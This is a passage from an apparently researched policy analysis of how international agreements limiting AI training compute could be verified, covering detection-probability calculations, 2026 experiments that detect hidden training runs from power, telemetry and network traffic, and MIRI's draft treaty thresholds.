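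The RAND working paper lists 15 further mechanisms as supplements, including satellite images, financial audits and security cameras. It describes them as either too limited to achieve any subgoal or clearly possible to get around. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, gave satellite imagery one of their best readiness ratings.

### The weakest subgoal

Under the weakest-link rule that Baker and colleagues use, the layers at the weakest subgoal set the overall detection probability. If the layers are independent, this gives:

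P = the lowest value, among the four subgoals, of 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₆)

Here p₁ to p₆ are the six layers' chances of catching a violation at that subgoal. Suppose every layer has a 40% chance at three of the subgoals, but only a 10% chance of finding an undeclared cluster. The chance that at least one layer catches the violation is then 95% at each of those three subgoals and 47% for the undeclared cluster, so a cheater builds an undeclared cluster and P is 47%. Doubling each layer's chance of finding the cluster to 20% would raise P to 74%.

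The rule assumes that the Prover knows which subgoal is weakest. A Prover that didn't know and picked one of the four at random would face an average detection probability of 83% in this example. That is one argument for keeping some checks secret, though secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws in them. The rule also assumes that the Prover cares only about avoiding detection. If an undeclared cluster costs far more than misusing declared chips, a government might accept the greater risk. For both reasons, the rule may underestimate the real chance of detection.

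The rule can also overestimate the chance of detection if a cheater splits a violation between two subgoals. Suppose the Verifier has a 40% chance of catching a full-sized violation at either one. If the chance of catching each half is 20%, the chance of catching at least one is 36%, so splitting helps the cheater. If the chance for each half is 30%, the combined chance is 51%, and the cheater does better with a single violation. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how quickly detection gets harder as violations get smaller, which nobody has measured for these layers.

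### How independent are the layers?

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If the layers were fully independent and each detected 40% of violations, together they would miss 0.6⁶, or about 5%, and detect 95%. If there were also a 30% chance of a common cause that defeats all six at once, the detection probability would fall to 0.7 × 0.95, or 67%. Improving every layer from 40% to 60% would then raise it only to 70%, while reducing the chance of the common cause from 30% to 10% would raise it to 86%.

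No single cause is likely to defeat all six layers without the Verifier noticing. Expelling the inspectors would stop most of the monitoring, but the Verifier would know. The more plausible shared causes of failure each affect several layers.

One is an incomplete list of chips. A chip that nobody has tracked will have no tap or sensor, and may also lack the features that would make it refuse forbidden work. The RAND paper acknowledges that such features are only partly a separate safeguard against undeclared clusters, because someone must first locate the chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, by other means. All three technical layers could therefore fail together at this subgoal. If they amount to a single layer, the Verifier has four independent chances instead of six, and at 40% each the detection probability is 87%.

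The three personnel layers can also fail together. If a government restricts a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, there may be nobody to report the violation, reveal it in an interview or pass information to a foreign agency. Intelligence agencies could still use other sources, such as intercepted communications. But if the personnel layers also counted as a single layer, the combined probability for undeclared clusters would fall to 64%.

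Taps and sensors share much of their equipment and many of their tests. Both need a cluster that each side trusts to analyze the data, and both may need to recognize code or data designed to mislead the Verifier. A flaw in that cluster or in those tests could affect both layers. If developers could train large models across thousands of consumer devices, this would undermine all three technical layers, though the authors expect that the personnel layers would become more useful because so many accomplices would be involved.

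The case for independence is stronger between the technical layers and the layers that rely on people. Defeating the technical layers takes specialists, and their number is limited. One academic estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. The more specialists a government recruits, the more people can expose the plan. A government that keeps its group very small avoids this risk but may lack the skills to deceive the devices.

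Having both technical and personnel layers raises the chance of detection, because a cause that defeats one kind may not defeat the other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one cause defeats all the technical layers, a separate 30% chance that another defeats all the personnel layers, and each layer otherwise has a 40% chance of detection. The overall detection probability is then 80%, compared with 67% if a single cause had a 30% chance of defeating all six layers.

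### From plausible solutions to working layers

The authors write that they were able to outline "plausible ways to address every implementation challenge we identified", including a range of possible evasion tactics. They think this suggests that states could build six layers that each provide meaningful evidence. But they expect that the on-chip and off-chip layers could be circumvented until research advances, so an agreement signed today would have to rely on the three personnel layers.

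Even if every problem in a layer has a plausible solution, the layer as a whole may be unlikely to work. If it needs ten solutions and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Most engineers would consider 90% very good odds for an untested idea.

The paper addresses this through redundancy, since states don't need every layer to succeed. If three technical layers each have a 35% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 72%. But several layers share some of the same problems. If three of the ten solutions each layer needs were the same for all three, the chance would fall to 63%.

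Baker and colleagues also propose more than one solution to many of the problems. For example, they describe four ways to stop a chip's owner from concealing some of its certificates. If two solutions each have a 70% chance of working, independently of each other, there is a 91% chance that at least one works, so it may be reasonable to assume a 90% chance of solving each such problem.

Their list of selected open problems gives a better idea of what each technical layer needs:

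- **On-chip features:** Researchers need a reliable way to identify the code, models and data in a chip, even if the owner tries to disguise them. They also need to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design, and to develop security features that outside experts have examined. Chipmakers then have to adopt these features.
- **Network taps:** The unsolved analysis of data traffic comes first. Engineers also have to design the taps or find suitable existing ones, and build small trusted clusters.
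- **Analog sensors:** Tests must expose code and data designed to fool re-execution, and models must predict how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should use. The sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures also need work.

If each of these 11 problems had a 90% chance of being solved, the three layers would have a 66%, 73% and 66% chance of working, and at least one would almost certainly work. At 50% per problem, those chances fall to about 6%, 13% and 6%, with a 23% chance that at least one layer works. The authors chose these problems partly because they are relatively hard and have received little attention, so a 50% chance per problem can't be ruled out. They don't estimate the chance of solving any of them, and the list leaves out easier problems that engineers would still have to solve.

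The way the authors chose their mechanisms also limits what the claim shows. A mechanism counted as part of a layer only if it "at least plausibly" met all their criteria, and those that a state could clearly get around became supplements. The remaining mechanisms were therefore bound to have plausible answers to the known problems. The result is still informative, because the search might have found no complete layer. But it provides little evidence about problems that the authors and their interviewees didn't think of, which red-teaming is meant to find.

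In early 2025, most of the listed problems were receiving little or no research. Computer security researchers usually assume that they can trust at least some of the companies that design, make or operate the chips, whereas a government trying to break an agreement might have all of them on its side. One funder announced $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for a related family of devices, and another expected to spend $2 million to $10 million on hardware mechanisms in 2025. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, then attacks by the best available teams, and only then mass production. Work on network monitoring has continued since early 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic in and out of a data center, but leaves the second subgoal, checking whether declared work complies, to other methods.

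Progress also has to come soon enough to be useful. The paper argues that no agreement could prevent violations of a given size indefinitely, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms more efficient. It presents verification as a way to give societies time to prepare for new AI capabilities. Taps and sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a dangerous training run still needs so much computing power that a large margin of error is acceptable.

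## What tests of monitoring on declared chips have shown

When Baker and colleagues published their six layers in July 2025, many of the devices the layers relied on did not exist. In 2026, several small teams began to build and test some of them. Their tests concern chips whose location the Verifier already knows. In most of them, the teams checked whether an outsider can tell that a chip is training a model rather than doing other work, such as answering customers' questions ("inference").

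### Reading a chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second and built a classifier that labels each stretch of about 30 seconds as training or not. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight chips working together. The runs included training language models with up to 70 billion weights, running larger ones, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

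The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When the researchers left one chip model out of the classifier's examples, it was still at least 99.4% accurate on that model. Training is easier to distinguish from inference because it takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, since the chip also has to work out how each weight should change. An operator can spread the extra energy this uses over a longer period, or reduce it by training less, but can't avoid using it.

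In five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented ways to disguise training, measured how many went undetected, and retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise of a kind it had seen. Across 20 families it had not seen, it caught 92.2% on average, but only 43–87% of the hardest disguises, which the researchers had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Those disguises evaded that earlier version up to 94% of the time. A state would presumably save its best disguise for an important run, so these figures are a better guide to performance against a hostile operator than the 98.2% is. Disguises that involved several chips at once were the least effective, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them.

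All these figures assume that the counters tell the truth, although the operator's own software reads them. Security researchers have broken many of the protections built into current chips, and the tamper-resistant counters and monitoring firmware that a Verifier would need "do not yet exist", according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

### Clamping a sensor to the power cable

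A sensor that belongs to the Verifier avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, because it then spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

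Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 samples of training in four disguises, which slowed the training by 28–69%. When tested on a kind of disguise that was absent from its training data, the classifier caught at least 99% of samples for three of the kinds, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so its success is little evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one.

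Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested instead recording a chip's permitted work and raising an alarm whenever later readings differ, the method they rated "High; under two years". Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier experiment that tested this with external sensors, so he ran one. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with only 168 million weights. Without having learned from any examples of training, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds.

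Scher and Thiergart didn't know whether each kind of work has a pattern distinctive enough to identify it. Kimpson found that it does for one small model on one chip, but the margin was thin. He also didn't disguise the work in ways designed to evade the detector, as a state would.

The check also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson used a recording from a single session, the check wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When he left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the check flagged all work of that kind. These failures are obvious. Tampering is more dangerous, because an operator who can alter the recording may stop the monitor from detecting training without causing any suspicious alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recording being made and regularly test the monitor on known training.

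He also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own data. When the model was reading a customer's prompt, which is lawful, one classifier labeled every sample as training. The other missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Both studies used a single H200 hosted by the same firm, Amodo Design, so different software and measuring equipment were apparently enough to make classifiers of a type that had scored 97% fail.

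### Power meters for whole buildings

Putting one meter on the cable that supplies a building would be much easier than putting probes on millions of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether such a meter would be enough to detect training. Unlike in inference, the chips in a large training run all compute together and then all exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second.

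The meter has to be fast enough to detect the rhythm. If a cycle takes one second and the meter reports one-second averages, each reading covers a full cycle and the rise and fall disappear. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the meter should take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The rhythm also drifts, for example when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it, so they use a tracking method from sonar that searches five minutes of readings for the most plausible slowly changing frequency.

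This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of eight ways to hide training defeated it. In its strongest form, this disguise evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

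These detection rates come entirely from simulated power readings. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, and they chose the size of the fluctuations in inference themselves. Their model also leaves out some things an operator who controls the building's power supply could do.

For a limit on training compute, a Verifier would also like to know how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues tried to infer this from energy use, with measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the number format and the data. A given electricity bill is therefore consistent with very different amounts of work. Two things limit the hidden computation:

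hidden operations ≤ the smaller of (unexplained energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (operations that fit into the spare time)

"Unexplained energy" is the difference between the most and the least energy that the declared work could have used, plus the uncertainty about cooling and idle power. In the worst case, it gives an upper bound on hidden work of 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work might use simpler operations. The researchers also constructed an actual schedule that hid 41%. A power meter alone therefore gives very little information about the total.

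If the Verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions apply, the bound falls substantially, to 5.9%. But 100,000 H100s at peak speed could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If the same percentage applied to them, the meter could still miss 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a training run at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How an interconnect limit works

A Verifier could use an interconnect limit to make large training runs impractical, instead of observing what chips do. The limit slows traffic between groups of chips, such as servers or racks, but not within them.

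Training moves far more data into and out of a group of chips than inference does. In training, each group holds a copy of the model. At each step, every copy processes different text and computes how the weights should change, and then all the copies combine their results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a group has to send about 1.34 terabytes and receive as much at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 260 gigabytes per second. Inference on 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, because only text goes in and out.

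With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending 1.34 terabytes takes over 15 days, and a thousand training steps that each send that much would take more than 40 years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100s in two servers, in a project for MIRI that Scher supervised. They trained two small language models and compared the traffic with that of inference for text, images and video. Training sent roughly 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They proposed an alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second. Image generation came close, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the threshold, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

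Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a published training method that exchanges results much less often. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second still triggered the alarm. They call this a "naive bypass attempt", and they published no error rates. Their monitor was software running on the Prover's own machines, and they describe that setup as trivially easy to fool. They report that Amodo Design has built a prototype that uses dedicated network processors to limit the traffic of individual server trays, which is closer to what a Verifier would need.

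### Why reinforcement learning may be slowed less

The calculation for DeepSeek-R1 applies to pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text and copies of the model exchange results at every step. In reinforcement learning, the model first makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the chips then adjust the weights. Making the attempts is inference, so it needs little communication between groups of chips.

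Suppose a limit makes the weight adjustments 100 times slower, so that a 30-day pretraining run takes 3,000 days. Now suppose that a 30-day reinforcement learning run spends 90% of its time on attempts, which the limit leaves alone. Those 27 days stay as they are, the other three become 300, and the run takes 327 days. The limit has slowed it by a factor of 11 instead of 100. (The new weights also have to reach the chips that make the attempts, which a limit would delay further.)

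Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their mechanism may not work for reinforcement learning and did not test it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay based on about a week's research, is more pessimistic and argues that the existing prototypes would hardly slow training at all. According to the essay, at least one of three stronger measures would be necessary:

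- Inspectors show that declared inference accounts for over 95% of the computation or memory in use.
- They erase the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They re-run samples of the output so precisely that less than 0.01% of it could carry hidden data. Current prototypes achieve about 1%.

The second measure is difficult because a hidden 1-gigabyte model would take up only about 0.005% of the memory of 100 large AI chips, so inspectors would have to confirm that almost nothing survived. The essay first stated that no known prototype reached any of the three thresholds. In a later note, its author expected prototypes of some of these measures within months.

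### Re-running work that varies slightly

Re-execution works only if the Verifier can tell honest variation in results from cheating. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this variation to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 and then 0.4, it gets 0.4. If it adds −1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to −1,000, then adds 1,000 and gets 0. Chips running a language model do huge numbers of such additions, not always in the same order, so honest runs of the same computation can give different results.

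One solution is to tolerate small differences. In the method *DiFR* (2025) describes, the Verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers as the operator and compares the words the two choose. An honest operator's output should then differ little from the Verifier's. From 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost without error whether an operator had secretly used a less precise version of the model. The tests also included simulated bugs and errors in how the operator picked words. All of these are faults that carelessness or cost-cutting could produce, and the tests did not include a hidden training run.

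Developers can also try to remove the differences. *LLM-42* generates text provisionally, checks it, and discards whatever does not match. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its system produces bit-for-bit identical output when the model, chip type, prompt and settings are the same. An inspector could then treat any difference as a fault, but the Prover would have to run its service on this system.

All three methods check inference, so their main use in verifying a limit on training would be to confirm that chips declared as serving customers are doing so. If re-running a sample suggests that producing the reported answers took 60% of the chip-hours, the owner has to explain the other 40%. The experiments by Choi and colleagues on small models are still the best evidence on checking a training run directly.

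### Network taps and sealed enclosures

To re-run anything, the Verifier needs a trustworthy record of what went in and out of the chips. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a device that sits behind a tap on a network cable and computes a hash of the passing traffic. Its design requires decisions, such as whether to hash whole packets or only their contents, and the Prover has to save exactly the data that the device hashes or the hashes will not match. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* points out that a tap high up in a data center's network misses traffic between chips that are connected lower down.

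Sarbakysh and Moskvin name two firms that have built prototype taps, Ulyssean and Amodo Design. Work on the complete system is at an early stage. *Fides*, an anonymous software testbed for taps, relays a progress report in which Amodo Design lists 17 necessary lines of engineering work and counts only four as active. (This is second-hand, and the numbers it gives for the other categories don't quite add up.)

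Both sides would also have to trust the tap itself. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both rivals can trust, because nobody can prove that a device contains no hidden flaw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way around this problem but does not test it. Sealed enclosures that would reveal any tampering with a chip are no more developed. An earlier version of that paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), lists them among proposed solutions, and none of the experiments above used one.

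### What false alarms would do

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of lawful workloads will raise 100 false alarms if it checks 10,000 of them. If there are also ten forbidden workloads and the monitor catches 95% of them, only about one alarm in 12 will be real. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be real.

The false-positive rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests was about 3% for 30-second stretches of work. A chip doing only lawful work runs through 2,880 such stretches a day, so at that rate the classifier would flag it 88 times daily. In practice, the classifier would probably flag a few unusual workloads repeatedly and leave most chips unflagged. A Verifier could make the classifier less sensitive, but would then miss more hidden training.

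Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during the 28.5 minutes of inference, which by his calculation is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. In a country with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, the monitors would run for a total of 2.4 million hours a day. If inspectors could handle one false alarm a day, the rate would have to be about one in 2.4 million hours, far lower than any test has shown.

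False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a cheat who is caught can blame a malfunction. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that a mismatched hash does not show whether the cause was fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. The essay recommends testing before the agreement starts to find the typical false alarms. Kimpson would treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not yet as an accusation, which is how the IAEA treats an anomaly. But every investigation takes inspectors' time and may require the Prover to reveal more about its work.

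### Which functions have been shown, and where

| Function | In a laboratory | At data-center scale | Against a hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing training from chip counters | Yes, on up to 8 chips | No | Partly, if the counters are truthful |
| Recognizing training from a power probe | Yes, on one chip | No | Partly, against four disguises |
| Noticing work that differs from the declaration | Yes, on one chip | No | Only against disguises not tuned to the detector |
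| Recognizing training from a building's power use | Only in simulation | No | Only in simulation |
| Measuring total computation from energy | Only roughly | No | No |
| Telling training from inference by network traffic | Yes, on four chips | No | One simple attempt |
| Confirming inference by re-running it | Yes | Not shown | Not against hidden training |
| Recording all traffic with secure taps | Prototypes only | No | No |

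The evidence in the right-hand column is weaker than it looks. In almost every case, the people who tried to defeat a monitor had built it themselves, and they had months and a handful of chips. Scher and Thiergart had in mind attacks by states that might spend billions of dollars. The 2026 work comes before the pilot programs and expert attacks that Baker and colleagues recommended. Several of the researchers have published their recordings or code, so outside teams have something to attack.

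The results are most encouraging for recognizing ordinary pretraining when the operator makes little effort to hide it. They are much weaker for measuring total computation, which a Verifier must know to check compliance with a limit in FLOP.

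## A proposed ban on large training runs and its low threshold

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would set the FLOP limit on training so low that inspectors could often just check whether a chip is training anything at all, without measuring how much computation it uses. The treaty aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join, and it might have to last for decades.

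### What the draft bans, monitors and allows

The draft treats the first training of a new model differently from later training of a finished one ("post-training"). Any further training of a model that predates the agreement also counts as post-training.

| Training compute (FLOP) | New model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
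| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The stricter rule for finished models exists because 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, and no treaty can recall those files, so a treaty can only limit how much anyone improves the models.

A developer who wants approval has to submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. That body can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

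The inspectors would see far more than under the Oxford scheme, so Scher and colleagues' proposal doesn't have to wait for secure monitoring features inside chips, which they expect to take another two to five years. Their standard is "justified confidence" that the other side is complying, but they don't specify the required probability of detection.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered site. Governments get 120 days to find, list and gather all such clusters, including chips sold years earlier. Large data centers stay where they are and keep their owners. Smaller clusters may have to move into a monitored building, where their owners can still use them remotely. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this fallback as reliable even if every monitoring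 device fails, though verifying compliance this way would be expensive.

### Sixteen chips for five years

The number 16 connects the hardware rule to the training limits. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues assume a violator would be faster, reaching 50% utilization and using 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's speed.

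| Limit (FLOP) | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |

An unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the lowest limit within weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this because they believe that models of that size are harmless with current algorithms and that two years is impractically long for a banned run. They don't do the calculation for the middle row, which is the most awkward because somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could download a powerful model and break the post-training limit in a few months.

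Hidden clusters may also be larger than the rule allows. The authors expect that clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find, and 100 H100s running at 40% utilization reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 289 days.

In a registered data center, the problem is speed. If 100,000 H100s worked on one run at 40% utilization, they would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in seven hours. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, the same chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either on-site inspectors would have to be able to stop a run themselves, or the connections between the chips would have to be too slow for training. A power meter for the whole building would be too slow, because it may need a day to detect a well-disguised run.

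### How other proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which name a threshold: MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The other four, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, concentrate on methods of verification. The last column of the table below gives the number of H100s that would reach the ban's threshold in one year at 40% utilization.

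| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | License or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 79 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | 790 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 79,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 79,000 |

A cluster of 79,000 H100s draws about 79 megawatts and is hard to hide, while a cluster of 79 draws about 80 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses. A lower limit also brings more owners under the rules, because many more companies and universities can afford 79 chips than 79,000.

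Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden clusters stops working first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should be less affected because inspectors follow each chip individually, although the cost rises with the number of owners.

Measurement errors also matter more when the limit is lower. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter could miss 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month on 100,000 H100s, which is 1.5% of a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but 15 times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

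A strict limit does make declared chips somewhat easier to monitor. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a company can lawfully train for months, and inspectors have to work out whether the total came to 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁷. Under MIRI's draft, any large training run without approval breaks the rules almost at once, so inspectors only have to recognize training, which is easier than measuring it. But a strict limit also makes the search for undeclared chips much harder, and a violator can choose to train on those instead.

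### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits more capable models each year because of algorithmic progress. In *AI software progress*, the research institute Epoch AI also uses this term for gains from better data and training techniques.

Several estimates put the gain at about threefold a year. Scher and colleagues take that figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about the same rate from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates a factor of about 3.5 from the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but one of its inputs comes from only two model families.

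Other estimates are very different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found a range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars, and attributes it to a shortage of good data. Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also reports that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. One of the higher figures comes from MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which forecasts that the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall by a factor of 20 in the next year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 200. That rate may be too high for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, which are the draft's main concern.

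There is also reason to expect slower progress under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large runs more than small ones, so developers limited to small runs would benefit less.

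Three times a year is a fair central estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out 2 or 20. If the yearly factor is a, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a³ in three years:

| Yearly factor | What 10²⁴ FLOP could then match (today's FLOP) | Limit with the same effect as 10²⁴ today | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²³ | 3.7 years |
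| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 20 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

In the central case, an unregistered cluster could do in 67 days what would now take it five years. To keep the original margin, governments would have to lower the registration limit from 16 H100s to less than one. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

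The draft sets the ban at a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model of the time, partly to leave a buffer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, the buffer lasts one year, and the draft is already almost that old. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. The next such invention might come with little warning.

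The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the limits can change sooner. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately lower them for 30 days. After that, the United States and China must both agree. To keep pace with a factor of three a year, the limit would have to fall by about 9% every month, and with each cut, smaller hidden clusters would matter.

### Training spread over many small sites

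The hardware rule assumes that a dangerous run needs many chips in one place, or at least a very fast connection between them. The draft prohibited linking small clusters for a joint run, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the original rule would have been hard to enforce against a violator who spread a run over many sites, each too small to register.

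According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips on different continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the draft's threshold. Nobody has shown that the approach works for the largest models. If it continues to improve, though, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, according to the paper.

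A MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs that nobody has tried. After this work, MIRI tightened its proposed rule to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model under the tighter rule would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

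That would mean tens of thousands of sites, all of which technicians would have to set up and maintain. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret from whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies. The number of sites helps the Verifier a great deal. If there are 20,000 sites and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 86%. If the chance per site is ten times smaller, that falls to 18%, and nobody has measured the actual chance per site. Inspectors who found one site would also have to connect it to the others, because its owner could claim to be doing nothing illegal.

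This argument is strongest for the largest runs. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP needs far fewer chips, and so fewer sites and fewer people who might reveal it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends combining whistleblowing, chip tracking, limits on the memory and computing power of clusters, and forensic accounting to trace spending. Chip tracking may matter most for small violations, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the site.

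### Checking a ban on research

If algorithms keep improving, a limit on compute can only delay dangerous models. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research, including work on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. In June 2026, Scher examined how governments could verify such restrictions. He did not settle exactly which research to restrict, although that affects how easy the restrictions are to verify.

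The compute rules would not cover much of this research. Scher cites a study by Barnett, who also helped write the draft, of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100s (half the registration limit), or about 10²¹ FLOP (a tenth of the lowest training limit). But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to overtake today's best models would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

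Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight would help uncover or discourage secret projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five monitor what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He notes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

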